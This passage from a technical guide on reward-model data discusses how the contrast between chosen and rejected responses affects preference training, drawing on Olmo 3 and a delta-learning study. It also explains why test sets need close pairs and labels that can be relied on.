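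The MultiPref dataset, which Kaufmann and colleagues used to test signals of preference strength, includes each annotator's judgment. Two experts and two crowdworkers, drawn from 227 annotators, judged each pair, and ties made up 26% of the data. A majority vote turns these judgments into ordinary pairs, but a unanimous vote then gets the same label as a 2–1 vote with one tie.

### Setting the contrast on purpose

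*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models whose developers deliberately widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses in their preference data. In one part of the data, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, wrote every rejected one, without anyone comparing the two responses.

For the other part, GPT models judged responses from several language models. The first version did no better than the developers' older data, probably because nearly all the responses were good. The developers then included responses from weak models in every set and used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters.

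| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older data | 55.5 |
| Judged responses, first version | 55.4 |
| Judged responses, with weak models in every set | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model against small model | 57.6 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 |

Wider contrast helped at each step. About two-thirds of the final 2.8-point gain comes from one reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard, so the gain is less general than it looks.

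Larger models tend to write longer responses, so training on these pairs can teach a model to be wordy. The Olmo developers therefore limited the length difference to 100 tokens in their chat and multi-turn data.

Length is only one of the habits that can give the answer away. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which the same two models always write the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature of style, such as bullet points, with probability p₊ and the rejected model with probability p₋. Someone who saw only that feature could identify the chosen response with probability

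½ + ½|p₊ − p₋|

If the large model uses bullet points 90% of the time and the small one 30%, a rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, will pick the large model's response in 80% of pairs. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this percentage.

In their experiments, training on responses written by many models and judged by an AI improved a 1-billion-parameter model by 4.8 points on average. When fixed pairs of models answered the same prompts without a judge, the average change was −0.1. Drawing the responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four trained models, but not to the level of the judged data.

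This conflicts with *Olmo 3*, where fixed pairs worked about as well as judged ones. The two projects trained different models on different prompts, and the Olmo developers also filtered by length, so it is hard to say which difference matters. A builder can reduce the risk by making sure no model always wins. Cui and colleagues did this by including models of several sizes from the same series, so similar styles appeared in both good and bad responses.

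### Why the test set needs close pairs

Even if wide pairs are best for training, a test set made of them hardly distinguishes a good reward model from a mediocre one. We can compare the imperfect scorer from the West-of-N example, which orders 72.5% of random pairs correctly, with a scorer whose errors are half as large.

| True difference in quality | Imperfect scorer | Scorer with half the error |
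|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 99% |
| 4 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The two differ by less than one percentage point on the widest pairs, but by 16 points on pairs one standard deviation apart. Close pairs also resemble the decisions a reward model makes late in training, when most of the language model's responses are fairly good.

This problem has already appeared in benchmarks. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench by 2025, while the leading model on RM-Bench scored only 56% on that benchmark's hard subset. The format of some of RewardBench's mathematics pairs also revealed which response was chosen, because the chosen responses put the answer in a box and the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer".

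Pairs with a small quality gap need more reliable labels than pairs with a large one. If the gap is 0.5 and one person labels each test pair, even a perfect reward model will agree with the labels only 62% of the time. The builder can collect many judgments per pair, which is affordable for a few hundred test pairs. The builder can also insert an error into a good response, which produces two similar texts, one of which is known to be better.

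These two kinds of close pair test different abilities, so the builder should report their results separately. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of several sizes on up to 15 million pairs from an online forum. The effect of more data depended on the type of test, which a single average would have hidden. The models improved steadily at spotting deliberately flawed responses, but mainly the larger ones improved on questions with a correct answer. Results on subjective preferences showed no clear trend, partly because some of those tests favored a particular style.

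A useful test set would also include pairs that people judged about equal, and some wide pairs as a basic check. All responses to the same prompt should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a model could learn from a training pair that a response is excellent, then get credit for recognizing it in a test pair.

### When plain pairs are better

When responses are long, the main reason to use pairs is that two responses are easier to remember than four. The difference in reading is smaller. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the conversation before the responses averages 2,638 characters and each response averages 1,695. The annotator reads the conversation only once, so a set of four would take only 56% more reading than a pair. But if a pilot shows that people contradict themselves much more often with four responses than with two, the builder should use pairs.

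Pairs also make sense when there are few annotators. A best-worst answer orders five pairs of items, but all five reflect one person's tastes and mistakes. With so few people, the builder also cannot tell whether they pick the best and the worst by the same standard, a problem that pair questions avoid.

A builder also has to choose how many prompts to cover. The same 28 responses' worth of reading could cover one prompt with all seven sets, seven prompts with one best-worst question each, or 14 prompts with one pair each. A reward model has to score responses to prompts it has never seen, so covering more prompts is probably better for training. The full seven-set design is more useful for a test set, or for a few prompts where a wrong ranking would have serious consequences.
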